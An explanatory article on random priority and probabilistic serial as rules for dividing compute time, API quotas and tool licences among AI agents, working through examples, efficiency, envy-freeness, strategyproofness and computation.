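# Probabilistic serial and random priority as rules for sharing compute and tool access among AI agents

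## The allocation problem and the properties a rule can have

Random priority (RP) and probabilistic serial (PS) are two rules for sharing scarce resources among claimants without payment. Both need only each claimant's ranking of the resources. Random priority, often called random serial dictatorship in the literature, puts the claimants in a random order and lets each in turn take its favourite of what remains. Under probabilistic serial, all claimants draw on their favourite available resource at the same speed and move to their next favourite when it runs out. Each claimant's share is what it has drawn. Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, mentions university housing and one round of New York City's school placement among the uses of random priority. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, knew of no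 place that used probabilistic serial.

The comparison between the two rules dates from Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001). They showed that random priority gives no agent a reason to misstate its ranking, but it can waste value and cause envy. Probabilistic serial is efficient and free of envy, but an agent can sometimes gain by lying. They also proved that no rule has all the properties one would want, so choosing either rule means giving up some of them.

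That choice now matters for AI agents, programs built on a language model that work through a task in many steps and call tools along the way. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter their models. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27.0 trillion in March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Agents that share a supply also interfere with each other. On April 15, 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, ran 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a single API key, the credential through which a program calls a model. Three copies failed with connection errors after about 45,000 tokens each, although the key had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another. The cause was timing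 more than scarcity, and by their account a five-second stagger would have saved all three. Still, the failure shows how little coordination there is among such agents. The theorems below concern idealised claimants, and researchers have tested few of them on AI systems.

### The model and a running example

The classical problem has n agents and n objects, one unit of each, and each agent must receive one unit in total. Each agent reports a strict ranking of the objects, without ties, and the rule turns these reports into an allocation. No money changes hands. Budish and colleagues trace the absence of prices to moral objections, as with human organs, or to the worry that prices favour the wealthy. For AI agents inside one company, the reason is that they have no money except what the company gives them. The company could issue artificial credits for agents to buy shares with, as Hylland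 and Zeckhauser proposed for human claimants in 1979, but each agent would then have to report *how much* more it values one resource than another. A ranking is simpler to report but leaves out this information. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, point out that probabilistic serial returns the same allocation whether an agent values its first choice far more than its second or only slightly more.

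Suppose three agents share one-hour blocks on three machines, A, B and C, with these rankings:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

This kind of disagreement is common with computers, because a chip's value depends on the job. *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse* (2026) starts from the example of teams that share a pool of accelerators (specialised chips for machine learning) and may disagree about which device is best.

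### Shares and lotteries

An allocation is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each machine. Each entry is a *share*, the fraction of that machine the agent receives. For example, agent 1 could get two thirds of A and one third of C, agent 2 one third of A and two thirds of C, and agent 3 all of B. Every row and every column adds up to one.

The operator can carry this out by dividing the hour, so that agent 1 runs on A and agent 2 on C for 40 minutes, and then they swap for the last 20. Alternatively, the operator can roll a die. If it lands on one to four, agent 1 gets A for the full hour and agent 2 gets C. If it lands on five or six, agent 2 gets A and agent 1 gets C. Either way, agent 3 has B for the full hour.

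The same table can describe both a lottery and a timetable because, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to one is a weighted average of tables that give each agent exactly one whole object. The weights can be used as probabilities in a lottery over whole machines or as fractions of the hour in a timetable. In the other direction, Schulman and Vazirani (2012) observe in *Allocation of Divisible Goods under Lexicographic Preferences* that an allocation of divisible goods can serve unchanged as a random allocation of indivisible ones. Theorems about shares therefore apply to both lotteries and timetables.

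The two can differ in practice. A job that needs an unbroken hour on A may get nothing from 40 minutes there, so a two-thirds chance of the full hour is valuable to it. A service that has to answer requests throughout the hour is better served by the guaranteed split. The difference shrinks when there are many small jobs. For example, *BOA Constrictor* (2026), a method for spending a fixed budget on rented GPUs, computes what fraction of each class of jobs should run on each type of chip, then assigns each job to a type at random with those probabilities.

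Several lotteries can also produce the same table of shares. Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment*, consider three agents with identical rankings, each with a one-third chance of every object. If the lottery draws evenly from all six possible assignments, any agent envies any other in half of the outcomes. If it draws evenly from only three assignments that rotate the objects around the group, each agent's chances stay the same, but agent 2 envies agent 1 in two thirds of the outcomes. In a similar example from Budish and colleagues, two agents rank four objects identically and each has a half chance of every object. These shares can come from a coin toss that gives one agent the best two objects and the other the worst two, or from a lottery that always gives each agent one of the best two. The classical properties mostly concern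 the table and do not distinguish such lotteries, but the difference might matter to an agent that meets the same neighbour round after round.

### Stochastic dominance

A rule that uses only rankings needs a way to compare bundles of shares that holds for any exact values consistent with those rankings. Economists first assume *additive value*, which means that a bundle's value is the sum over resources of amount times value per unit. Half of A is then worth half as much as A.

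One bundle *stochastically dominates* another if, for every k, it contains at least as much of the agent's top k resources in total, and more for some k. Kawase and colleagues compare the bundles (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the three resources listed in the agent's order of preference. The running totals are 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for the first bundle and 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the second. The first bundle dominates because its total is higher for k = 1 and k = 2 and equal for k = 3.

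Why running totals? Write $v_1 > v_2 > v_3$ for the agent's values per unit and $T_1, T_2, T_3$ for the running totals. The value of a bundle then equals

$$(v_1 - v_2)\,T_1 + (v_2 - v_3)\,T_2 + v_3\,T_3.$$

Since none of the multipliers is negative, a bundle whose totals are all at least as large as another's is worth at least as much under any values that fit the ranking. The converse also holds, because a bundle with a smaller total at some step k is worth less under values with a wide enough gap just after the k-th choice.

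Neither (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) nor (0, 1, 0), which guarantees the agent its second choice, dominates the other. Their running totals are 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for the first bundle and 0, 1 and 1 for the second, so the second is behind after one step and ahead after two. With values of 10, 9 and 0, the first bundle is worth 8.9 and the second 9, but with values of 10, 2 and 0, the first is worth 8.2 and the second 2. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) calls dominance a strong requirement, and Schulman and Vazirani remark that in most pairs of bundles neither dominates. Many properties therefore have a strong version, which requires the agent's own bundle to be at least as good as the alternative for all values that fit its ranking, and a weak version, which requires only that the alternative not dominate it.

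### Efficiency, fairness and honesty

A lottery is *ex post efficient* if no outcome it can produce leaves open a trade that would help some agent and harm none. In the running example, suppose the draw gives A to agent 1, B to agent 2 and C to agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 each hold their last choice, and swapping would give them their second and first choices, respectively. Three of the six ways to hand out the three machines whole leave a swap like this open, so an ex post efficient lottery never draws those three.

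*Ordinal efficiency* applies to the shares, or chances, that agents hold before the draw. It requires that no other allocation give every agent a bundle at least as good, and some agent a better one, in the sense of stochastic dominance. Manea's example, a simplification of one by Bogomolnaia and Moulin, uses four agents to show how this differs from efficiency of the final outcomes. Agents 1 and 2 rank four machines A, B, C, D, while agents 3 and 4 rank them B, A, C, D. Random priority gives each agent in the first pair 5/12 of A and 1/12 of B, each agent in the second pair 5/12 of B and 1/12 of A, and everyone a quarter each of C and D. Every possible outcome is efficient, so checking outcomes one at a time would not reveal any waste. Yet each agent in the first pair could trade its twelfth of B for a twelfth of A held by the second pair. Every agent would then be better off, with a half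 share of its favourite and nothing of its second choice.

*Equal treatment of equals*, the mildest fairness requirement, is that agents with identical reports receive identical shares. If agent 2 changed its report to A, B, C, it would have to receive the same shares as agent 1. First come, first served does not meet this requirement.

*Envy-freeness* goes further and requires that no agent prefer another agent's bundle to its own. In the strong, ordinal form, this must hold for every additive valuation that fits the agent's ranking. Giving each of the three agents a third of every machine is envy-free but wasteful, because agents 1 and 3 would both gain by trading agent 1's third of B for agent 3's third of A. Removing waste one trade at a time can create envy. After this trade, agent 1 holds two thirds of A and a third of C, and agent 2, which still has a third of everything and also ranks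 A first, envies agent 1.

*Strategyproofness* means that no agent can do better by misreporting than by telling the truth, whatever the others report. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) states it through dominance, requiring the bundle from an honest report to be at least as good, step by step, as the bundle from any lie. The equal split is strategyproof because it ignores the reports. A queue ordered by self-declared urgency is not, and *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a roadmap for sharing research computers across institutions, predicts that users will exaggerate their urgency under such a queue.

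The *incentive ratio* measures how far a rule falls short of being strategyproof. It is the largest factor by which an agent can multiply its value by misreporting, over all cases. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. If the largest proportional gain from misreporting is a rise in value from 0.60 to 0.72, the ratio is 1.2. Garg and colleagues cite an upper bound of 1.5 for probabilistic serial.

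### Compute, quotas and permissions

Compute comes closest to the textbook allocation problem because machine time is divisible, there are several types of machine, and agents have reason to rank them differently. It differs from the textbook problem in that a share can be too small to use. In *BOA Constrictor*, each class of job has a minimum allocation on each type of GPU and makes no progress with less.

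API quotas are divisible too, but there are few types of them. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. Each cap covers a whole organisation, and the capacity refills continuously, so whoever runs the organisation's agents has a steady flow to divide among them. A sample response in Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* shows one workspace (a subdivision of an organisation's account) with 500,000 of the organisation's 10,000,000 input tokens per minute. *Rate limits and quotas*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, explains that AWS's limits cover whole families of models, so all versions of Claude Opus share one quota. An agent might therefore have three families to rank, or just one.

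When there is only one pool, agents have nothing to rank and can report only how much they need. The usual rule is *max-min fairness*, which raises all allocations equally, stopping each agent at its stated demand, until the supply runs out. If three agents ask for 20,000, 50,000 and 90,000 tokens per minute from a pool of 100,000, they get 20,000, 40,000 and 40,000. *Dominant resource fairness* (DRF) extends this rule to agents that need several resources by applying max-min fairness to each agent's largest fractional use of any one resource. If each job of one agent takes 10% of the GPUs and 5% of the processor cores, and each job of another takes 5% of the GPUs and 10% of the cores, each agent gets two thirds of the resource it uses most and one third of the other.

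An agent either has permission to use a tool or doesn't. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, users can limit which tools a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for a subtask) can use. Often, giving one agent permission takes nothing away from another. In those cases, the only question is whether the agent should have the tool, which no ranking can settle. Tools become scarce when the number of seats is limited, as with ten licences for a piece of software or a cap on simultaneous connections to a database. A seat can't be divided, so two thirds of a seat can only mean a two-thirds chance of getting it or use of it for two thirds of the time.

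### What the classical theorems assume

The theorems assume simpler conditions than any of these cases. They give every agent one unit in total, but a coding agent with forty files to check may want far more than an agent with one. They assume that agents rank items strictly, but two identical GPUs would tie. They also assume that an agent knows what is good for it, and *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence on this point. It had six leading models spend a shared budget across several problems. Under moderate pressure and without tools, an equal split of the budget beat the models' own allocation for three of the six.

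The assumption that value is additive is perhaps the hardest to defend. Agyemang and colleagues report that a single coding session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls, each dependent on the one before, and that an agent typically cannot recover when a call fails midway. Receiving nine tenths of the tokens it needs may therefore be worth nothing to the agent. Additivity also fails when an agent needs resources together, such as a model quota and a seat on the database the model is to query.

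The remaining assumptions are that all claims are equal, that there is one round, and that each agent has one identity. In practice, an operator may well care more about an agent repairing an outage than one tidying documentation. Quotas also refill by the minute, and the same agents return. The identity assumption is a problem because every AI agent claims resources on behalf of a *principal*, a person or organisation that can start a second agent far more easily than a family can enrol a second child in a school lottery. According to Anthropic, each teammate in a Claude Code agent team is a separate Claude instance, so a rule that counts instances would give a team of five as many claims as five principals with one agent each.

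## Random priority: drawing an order and letting agents choose

In the running example, agent 1 ranks the machines A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them A, C, B, and agent 3 ranks them B, A, C. Random priority draws one of the six possible orders of the agents with equal probability, and the table shows what each agent takes in each order.

| Order drawn | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
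| 1, 2, 3 | A | C | B |
| 1, 3, 2 | A | C | B |
| 2, 1, 3 | B | A | C |
| 2, 3, 1 | C | A | B |
| 3, 1, 2 | A | C | B |
| 3, 2, 1 | C | A | B |

Agent 1 receives A in three of the six orders, B in one and C in two, so its shares of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Agent 2's shares are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and agent 3's are 0, 5/6 and 1/6. The operator can draw one order and carry it out, or split the hour according to these shares, though a fixed slice may go unused if its holder finishes early.

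Many resources come in amounts that do not match what one agent may use, so the operator gives each agent an allowance. On its turn, an agent fills its allowance from the remaining resources it prefers most. Suppose A has 90 free minutes, B has 60 and C has 30, and each agent may use 60. In the order 2, 1, 3, agent 2 takes 60 minutes on A. Agent 1 takes the last 30 minutes on A and 30 on B. Agent 3 takes the last 30 minutes on B and, with A gone, 30 on C.

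The operator has to fix the allowance in advance, because an agent that chose its own could ask for too much. Each agent also has to take its whole allowance in one turn, because an agent that picks over several turns can sometimes gain by not taking its favorite first. Suppose two agents alternate, each taking one of four machines at a time until both have two. Agent 1 goes first and ranks the machines A, B, C, D, while agent 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. If agent 1 takes A first, agent 2 takes B, and agent 1 ends up with A and C. If agent 1 takes B first, agent 2 takes C, and agent 1 can then take A, so it gets its two favorite machines.

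Giving each agent a single turn removes this temptation but makes an agent's place in the order matter more. In *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, when there are more objects than agents, the first agent takes one object plus all the surplus, and every other agent takes one. With ten machines and three agents, the first agent would get eight.

### Why honesty pays

For any fixed order, the agents ahead of agent i choose without regard to i's report, so the report changes neither i's turn nor the set of machines left when that turn comes. The report only determines which of those machines i receives, and i gets its favorite by reporting honestly.

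The same argument covers the lottery. For every k, an honest agent receives one of its top k machines in every order that leaves any of them for its turn, and no lie can get it one in any other order. An honest report therefore gives running totals at least as large as those from any lie at every step, which is the strong form of strategyproofness. This also holds with allowances, because filling an allowance from the top of the ranking gives the largest running totals that the remaining supply permits.

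The proof needs an order that does not depend on the agents' reports. If an operator draws ten orders and keeps the one that gives the most agents their first choice, each agent's report influences which order the operator keeps, so the proof no longer applies.

Random priority also treats agents evenly before the order is drawn. Two agents with identical reports get equal shares, because each order is as likely as the one in which they swap places. Each agent also does at least as well as it would with an equal split of every machine. When an agent in position k or earlier chooses, at most k − 1 machines are gone, so at least one of its top k is left. With n agents, its chance of being in one of those positions is k/n, so it gets one of its top k machines with probability at least k/n. An equal split would give it a total share of exactly k/n in those machines.

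### Why no trade remains after the draw

Every outcome of random priority is efficient, meaning that no reassignment would help at least one agent and harm none. If such a reassignment existed, the first agent in the order whose machine changed would have to get one it prefers, since rankings have no ties. But everyone ahead of it would keep the same machine, so the preferred machine was available on its turn, and it would have chosen it then.

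Conversely, every efficient assignment is the outcome of some order, by a theorem of Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1998) that Manea cites. In the running example, the six orders produce three different assignments, the only three in which no swap would benefit everyone involved. Random priority therefore gives every efficient assignment some chance, which is the source of the waste discussed below.

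### Choosing in turn or submitting a list

An operator can run random priority in two ways. It can let the agents choose one by one, or it can collect all their rankings at once and choose on each agent's behalf, as *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) describes. Both versions are strategyproof and give honest agents the same shares, but people make far more mistakes when they submit rankings than when they choose in turn.

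In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where an agent could depart from it, the worst outcome from following it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if every agent has such a strategy. Choosing in turn meets this standard. For example, if agent 1 prefers B to C and only those two are left on its turn, it can guarantee itself B by taking it, and the only alternative is C.

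If agent 1 submits a list, it has to commit before it knows what will be left. An honest list (A, B, C) can get it C, while a false one (B, A, C) can get it B or even A. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant, because the best result of the lie is better than the worst result of honesty. Honesty is still dominant, because the lie does not give a better result in any order, but to see this the agent has to compare the two lists order by order. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent can recognise it as dominant without this kind of case-by-case reasoning.

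Li also tested the difference in the laboratory with 144 people from Ohio State University's student population. They played in groups of four for four cash prizes worth between nothing and $1.25. Everyone could see the value of each prize, so it was clear which to prefer. With lists, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, against 7% when players chose in turn. The error rate with lists fell from 43% in the first five rounds to 29% in the last five, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.10), while the rate for choosing in turn stayed near 7%. The sample is modest, at 18 groups for each version, but the gap is large. The experiment tested people, and language models might make mistakes in other places.

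An obviously strategyproof mechanism can still require an agent to plan far ahead. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, point out that if White can always force a win at chess, White's winning strategy is obviously dominant, even though it isn't obvious in the ordinary sense. They define stricter grades according to how many of its own future moves an agent has to plan. In the strictest grade an agent plans none, and every mechanism that meets it can be run as a sequence in which each agent moves at most once and picks from a menu. Random priority played in turn has this form once the operator has drawn the order. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, show that it is the only mechanism that is obviously strategyproof, efficient after the draw and symmetric between agents.

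Turns also require less trust in the operator, which is particularly useful when the agents belong to different companies. Li shows that the obviously strategyproof rules are the ones an operator can carry out using only promises that each agent can check for itself. An agent that chooses in turn sees what is left and receives what it picks, so it does not have to trust the operator's handling of anyone else's list. However, it cannot check whether the order was random. Honest choice would still be optimal under a rigged order, but the rule would no longer be fair, so a public draw is worth having. Turns can also be slower than lists, which an operator can collect all at once, because an agent that hangs holds up everyone behind it.

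### Envy

Random priority is not envy-free. Suppose agent 1 in the running example values an hour on A at 1, on B at 0.9 and on C at 0. Its own shares of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 are worth 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Agent 3's shares of 0, 5/6 and 1/6 would be worth 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75 to agent 1, so agent 1 prefers them to its own.

Agent 1 does worse because it competes with agent 2 for A, and when it misses A, B is often gone too. Agent 3 chooses B first and misses it only when the order is 2, 1, 3. Agent 1 cannot exploit this by reporting agent 3's ranking, because both would then compete for B and each would get it only half the time.

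How much this matters depends on how close the second choice is in value to the first. If C is worth 0 and A is worth 1, agent 1 envies agent 3 only when B is worth more than 0.75. Agent 1 therefore has no envy under some values that fit its ranking. This holds in general because random priority satisfies weak envy-freeness, meaning that no agent's bundle is dominated by another's. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* adds that envy disappears when agents have lexicographic preferences, meaning that any increase in the chance of getting the favourite outweighs everything ranked below it. A job that runs well on one type of chip and poorly on every other comes close to this. Envy is more likely among agents with two nearly interchangeable options.

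### Waste before the draw

In the four-agent example above, there was waste in the shares of the two most popular machines. A version adapted from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, in which the agents also disagree about the other two machines, shows where the waste comes from. Agents 1 and 2 rank the machines A, B, C, D, and agents 3 and 4 rank them B, A, D, C.

Two thirds of the time, the first two agents in the order come from different pairs. One takes A, the other takes B, and the remaining two agents take C and D according to taste. In the other third, both agents of one pair go first. If these are agents 1 and 2, one of them takes A and the other settles for B, which agents 3 and 4 both wanted most. Agents 3 and 4 then take D and C. If agents 3 and 4 go first, the same thing happens the other way round. The resulting shares are:

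| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2, random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Agents 3 and 4, random priority | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Agents 1 and 2, alternative | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agents 3 and 4, alternative | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The alternative is feasible, and all four agents prefer it. For agents 1 and 2, the running totals rise from 5/12, 1/2, 11/12 and 1 to 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1. With values of 10, 6, 3 and 0, each one's expected value would rise from about 5.9 to 6.5. The agents could make this trade only before the draw, by exchanging chances, because the agent stuck with B and the agent stuck with A appear in different outcomes.

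Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a general test for this kind of waste. In their test, an arrow runs from one machine to another whenever some agent has a chance of getting the first but prefers the second. The shares are ordinally efficient exactly when the arrows form no loop. In the four-agent example, agent 1 has a chance of B and prefers A, while agent 3 has a chance of A and prefers B, so the arrows form a loop. In the three-agent example, the arrows run only from C to B and A and from B to A, so random priority wastes nothing. If agents may refuse some machines, random priority can even leave unused part of a machine that another agent wants.

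### Whether the waste persists in large markets

Manea studied how common such loops are and found that, with one unit of each object, the fraction of all possible combinations of agents' rankings for which random priority is ordinally efficient falls to zero as the numbers of agents and objects grow together.

In the proof, Manea calls an object *special* if every efficient assignment gives it to an agent that ranks it first. Suppose no object is special. Then for any object, some efficient assignment gives it to an agent that prefers another. Some order produces that assignment, so under random priority the agent has a positive chance of getting the object, and an arrow leads from it to the agent's favourite. That favourite is not special either, so another arrow leads on from it. Because there are finitely many objects, the path eventually returns to one it has already visited, which completes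 a loop. Random priority can therefore be ordinally efficient only if some object is special, and Manea shows that the chance of this approaches zero as problems grow.

Rankings in practice are not random, since agents tend to prefer the newest accelerators. The result still holds when some objects are more popular than others, as long as the ratio of the highest popularity to the lowest stays bounded. If all agents have the same ranking, no loop can form and nothing is wasted.

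Manea separately treats the case of a company with thousands of identical chips of a few types. With only two types, random priority never produces this kind of waste. With m types in equal supply, suppose each type is s times as popular as the next. As the number of copies grows, random priority is almost surely inefficient if s is at most m − 2 and almost surely efficient if s is above m − 1. For four types of chip, the shares are almost sure to contain some waste if each type is at most twice as popular as the next, and almost sure to contain none if each is more than three times as popular. If the company instead buys three or more types in proportion to expected demand, almost every agent gets its first choice, but the probability that the shares are ordinally efficient still goes to zero as the number of copies grows.

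Manea's criterion reveals little about the size of the loss, since it counts a loop as waste however small the chances in it. Che and Kojima (2010) study the size in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*. In their model, each agent draws a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and takes its favourite remaining object on arrival, which is the same as drawing an order. In a small market, either A or B may run out first, so some agents who wanted A end up with B, and some who wanted B end up with A. As the number of copies of each type grows, the times at which the types run out approach fixed values that are the same for every agent. In an example with two objects and four agents, each agent has a 1/12 chance of getting its less preferred object, and this chance falls towards zero as the numbers of copies and agents grow together.

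Parag Pathak's analysis of New York City school assignment data fits both accounts. Manea reports that about half of the students would have done better under probabilistic serial and about 6% under random priority, while the two outcomes were not comparable for the rest. Che and Kojima, citing the same work, report that the difference was small. The waste is therefore probably minor for a large pool of a few chip types. It may not be minor for a dozen different machines or a handful of tool licences, and adding more kinds of resource makes waste more likely.

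### Computing the shares

Carrying out random priority takes one pass through the agents, but an operator that wants to split the hour needs the exact shares, which are much harder to compute. An agent's share of a machine is the fraction of all possible orders in which it receives that machine. Ten agents have 3,628,800 orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* that computing a single share is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check one at a time. Computer scientists take this as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for the general case.

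*Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) gives methods that compute the shares efficiently when there are few types of agent or few objects. These exceptions may be common among AI agents. For example, a fleet of a hundred agents that run three kinds of job may have only three different rankings.

In all other cases the operator can sample. It draws N orders, runs the rule on each and averages the results. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the probability that the average for one share is off by ε or more is at most

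$$2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

To estimate one share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, it is enough to sample N ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 orders, however many agents there are. With 100 agents and 100 machines, about 64,500 orders are enough to have that confidence in all 10,000 shares at once, and a computer can run through them quickly.

Sampling orders controls the absolute error in an agent's estimated share, but not the relative error. Saban and Sethuraman (2013), in *The Complexity of Computing the Random Priority Allocation Matrix*, show that it is hard even to decide whether an agent has any chance of getting a given object, so no efficient algorithm can estimate every share to within a fixed percentage unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. This hardly matters for dividing an hour, because the difference between a share of zero and one in a million is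 negligible. Estimating total value needs more care. Caragiannis and Homrighausen (2024), in *Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship*, prove that the number of sampled orders needed to estimate the expected total to within a given percentage grows in proportion to the number of agents, n. The total may depend almost entirely on one agent that gets its favourite only when it comes first, which happens in one order out of n.

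Honest reporting is also exactly optimal with sampled shares, however many orders the operator draws. In each order, an honest report gives running totals at least as large as any lie would, and averaging preserves this. However, agents with identical reports may receive sampled shares that differ by a percentage point or two. The operator must draw the orders without looking at the reports. For example, stopping as soon as the estimates look stable would let the reports influence how many orders count.

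Averaging, however, assumes that value is additive, which a single draw of whole machines does not require. Suppose agent 1 in the running example has a job that needs 40 minutes on one machine and is worthless with less. Any machine will do, though the agent prefers A to B and B to C. If the agent reports honestly, it gets 30 minutes on A, 10 on B and 20 on C, and the job fails. If it ranks C first, it gets the full hour there, because no other agent ever takes C before it.

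## Probabilistic serial: drawing on resources at equal speed

Probabilistic serial replaces the random order with a clock that runs from 0 to 1. Every agent draws one unit per unit of time, always from its favourite remaining resource, so by time 1 it has drawn one unit in total. Economists call the procedure the simultaneous eating algorithm. Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues (2014), in *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, trace it to Crès and Moulin, who proposed it for a simpler problem in which all agents rank the objects in the same order.

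In the running example, agent 1 ranks the machines A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them A, C, B, and agent 3 ranks them B, A, C. The clock then has three phases:

| Time | Agent 1 draws on | Agent 2 draws on | Agent 3 draws on | End of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | A | A | B | A runs out |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | B | C | B | B runs out |
| 3/4 to 1 | C | C | C | C runs out |

Agents 1 and 2 use up A at time 1/2, when agent 3 has drawn half of B. Agent 1 then joins agent 3 on B, and they use up the rest by time 3/4, while agent 2 draws on C alone. Agents 1 and 3 then move to C, and all three agents share what is left of it equally. Agent 1 ends up with 1/2 of A, 1/4 of B and 1/4 of C, agent 2 with 1/2 of A and 1/2 of C, and agent 3 with 3/4 of B and 1/4 of C.

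The clock is used only to calculate these numbers, and no machine has to serve two agents at once. For the first 30 minutes of the real hour, agent 1 can run on A, agent 2 on C and agent 3 on B. For the next 15, agent 1 runs on B, agent 2 on A and agent 3 on C. For the last 15, agent 1 runs on C, agent 2 on A and agent 3 on B. An operator that prefers to assign whole hours can draw one of these three assignments at random, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

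Random priority draws from the same three assignments, but with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Probabilistic serial gives agent 1 its second choice more often, which leaves agent 3 with C more often. Whatever exact values the agents place on the resources, agent 1 does better under probabilistic serial, agent 3 does better under random priority, and agent 2 gets the same from both.

### The version a scheduler would run

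Nothing changes between the moments at which resources run out, so a program can jump from one to the next, as the pseudocode in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026) does. The program keeps track of each resource's remaining supply, the number of agents drawing on it, and each agent's place in its own ranking. It then repeats three steps until the clock reads 1:

1. Divide each resource's remaining supply by the number of agents drawing on it, which gives the time it will last. Take the smallest of these times, or the time left on the clock if that is shorter.
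2. Advance the clock by this amount, credit every agent with the same amount of its current resource, and reduce the supplies accordingly.
3. Move each agent whose resource has run out to the next one in its ranking that still has supply.

At the start of the example, A will last until time 1/2 and B until time 1, so the program jumps to 1/2, when A runs out. Two agents then share the remaining half unit of B, which will last another 1/4. C would last a full unit of time, so the program jumps to 3/4, when B runs out. A resource with several identical copies starts with a larger supply.

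*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) notes that each pass through the loop empties at least one resource, so with m resources there are at most m passes. One pass takes at most m divisions and n additions to shares, and over the whole run each of the n agents moves down its ranking at most m times. For 100 agents and 100 machines, this is about 30,000 simple operations, which take a computer a fraction of a second. The resulting shares are exact, whereas random priority shares usually have to be estimated by sampling when the group is large.

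*Incentive Analysis of Collusion* also shows that a round-robin can reproduce the rule. The operator cuts every resource into many small equal pieces, and the agents take turns picking one each. With 15-minute pieces, the example takes four rounds. In the first two, agents 1 and 2 pick from A and agent 3 picks from B, which uses up A. In the third, agents 1 and 3 take the last two pieces of B and agent 2 takes a piece of C. In the fourth, each agent takes a piece of C. Probabilistic serial is therefore one of the rules under which agents pick over several turns. Like other such rules, it can reward an agent for not taking its favourite first.

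Real quotas often nest, as when two model families have separate limits and also share a joint one. Budish and colleagues extended the rule to nested limits. The only change to the loop is that reaching a joint limit closes every resource in the group at once. *Random Matching with Minimums* (2026) covers resources that need a minimum number of users, as a rented cluster might to justify its cost. Its algorithm still runs in polynomial time, and the number of values it computes at each step is at most the number of resources plus one.

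### Why no agent envies another

While an agent's favourite resource lasts, the agent draws on it as fast as anyone, so nobody can end up with more of it. The same reasoning covers the agent's top k resources for every k. Let T be the time when the last of these k resources runs out, or 1 if any of them lasts to the end. Until T, at least one of them is available, so the agent draws only on them and gets exactly T in total. No other agent draws faster, and nobody can draw on these resources after T. The agent therefore gets at least as much of its own top k as anyone else does, for every k. This is the strong form of envy-freeness.

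An agent's top k resources contain k units in total, and n agents need at least k/n of the allotted time to use them up. The agent draws only from these resources until they run out, so its total share of them is at least k/n. An equal split would give it k/n, and random priority guarantees at least that much too.

Under random priority, agent 1, which valued A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, envied agent 3. Under probabilistic serial, agent 1 values its own shares at 0.725 and agent 3's at 0.675. Going by its title, *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (2026) shows that under random priority an agent never values another's shares at more than √2, or about 1.41, times its own. Neither rule prevents envy after the draw, when one agent has the hour on A and another has the hour on C.

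### Why no trade remains before the draw

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's arrow test shows that probabilistic serial is ordinally efficient. Suppose an agent ends up with some of X although it prefers Y, so that an arrow runs from X to Y. The agent would have started on X only after Y ran out, so Y ran out before X. Every arrow therefore points to a resource that ran out earlier, and the arrows cannot form a loop, because some resource would then have to run out before itself. In the running example, A runs out first, then B, then C, and the arrows run from C to B and A, and from B to A. In the four-agent example, where random priority left each agent a twelfth of a machine it wanted to trade away, probabilistic serial produces the better allocation directly.

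The proof does not depend on the agents' speeds. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that varying the speeds lets the procedure produce every ordinally efficient allocation and no others. An operator could therefore let an agent that is repairing an outage draw its whole unit in the first half of the procedure. The allocation would still be ordinally efficient, though the other agents might prefer that agent's share to their own.

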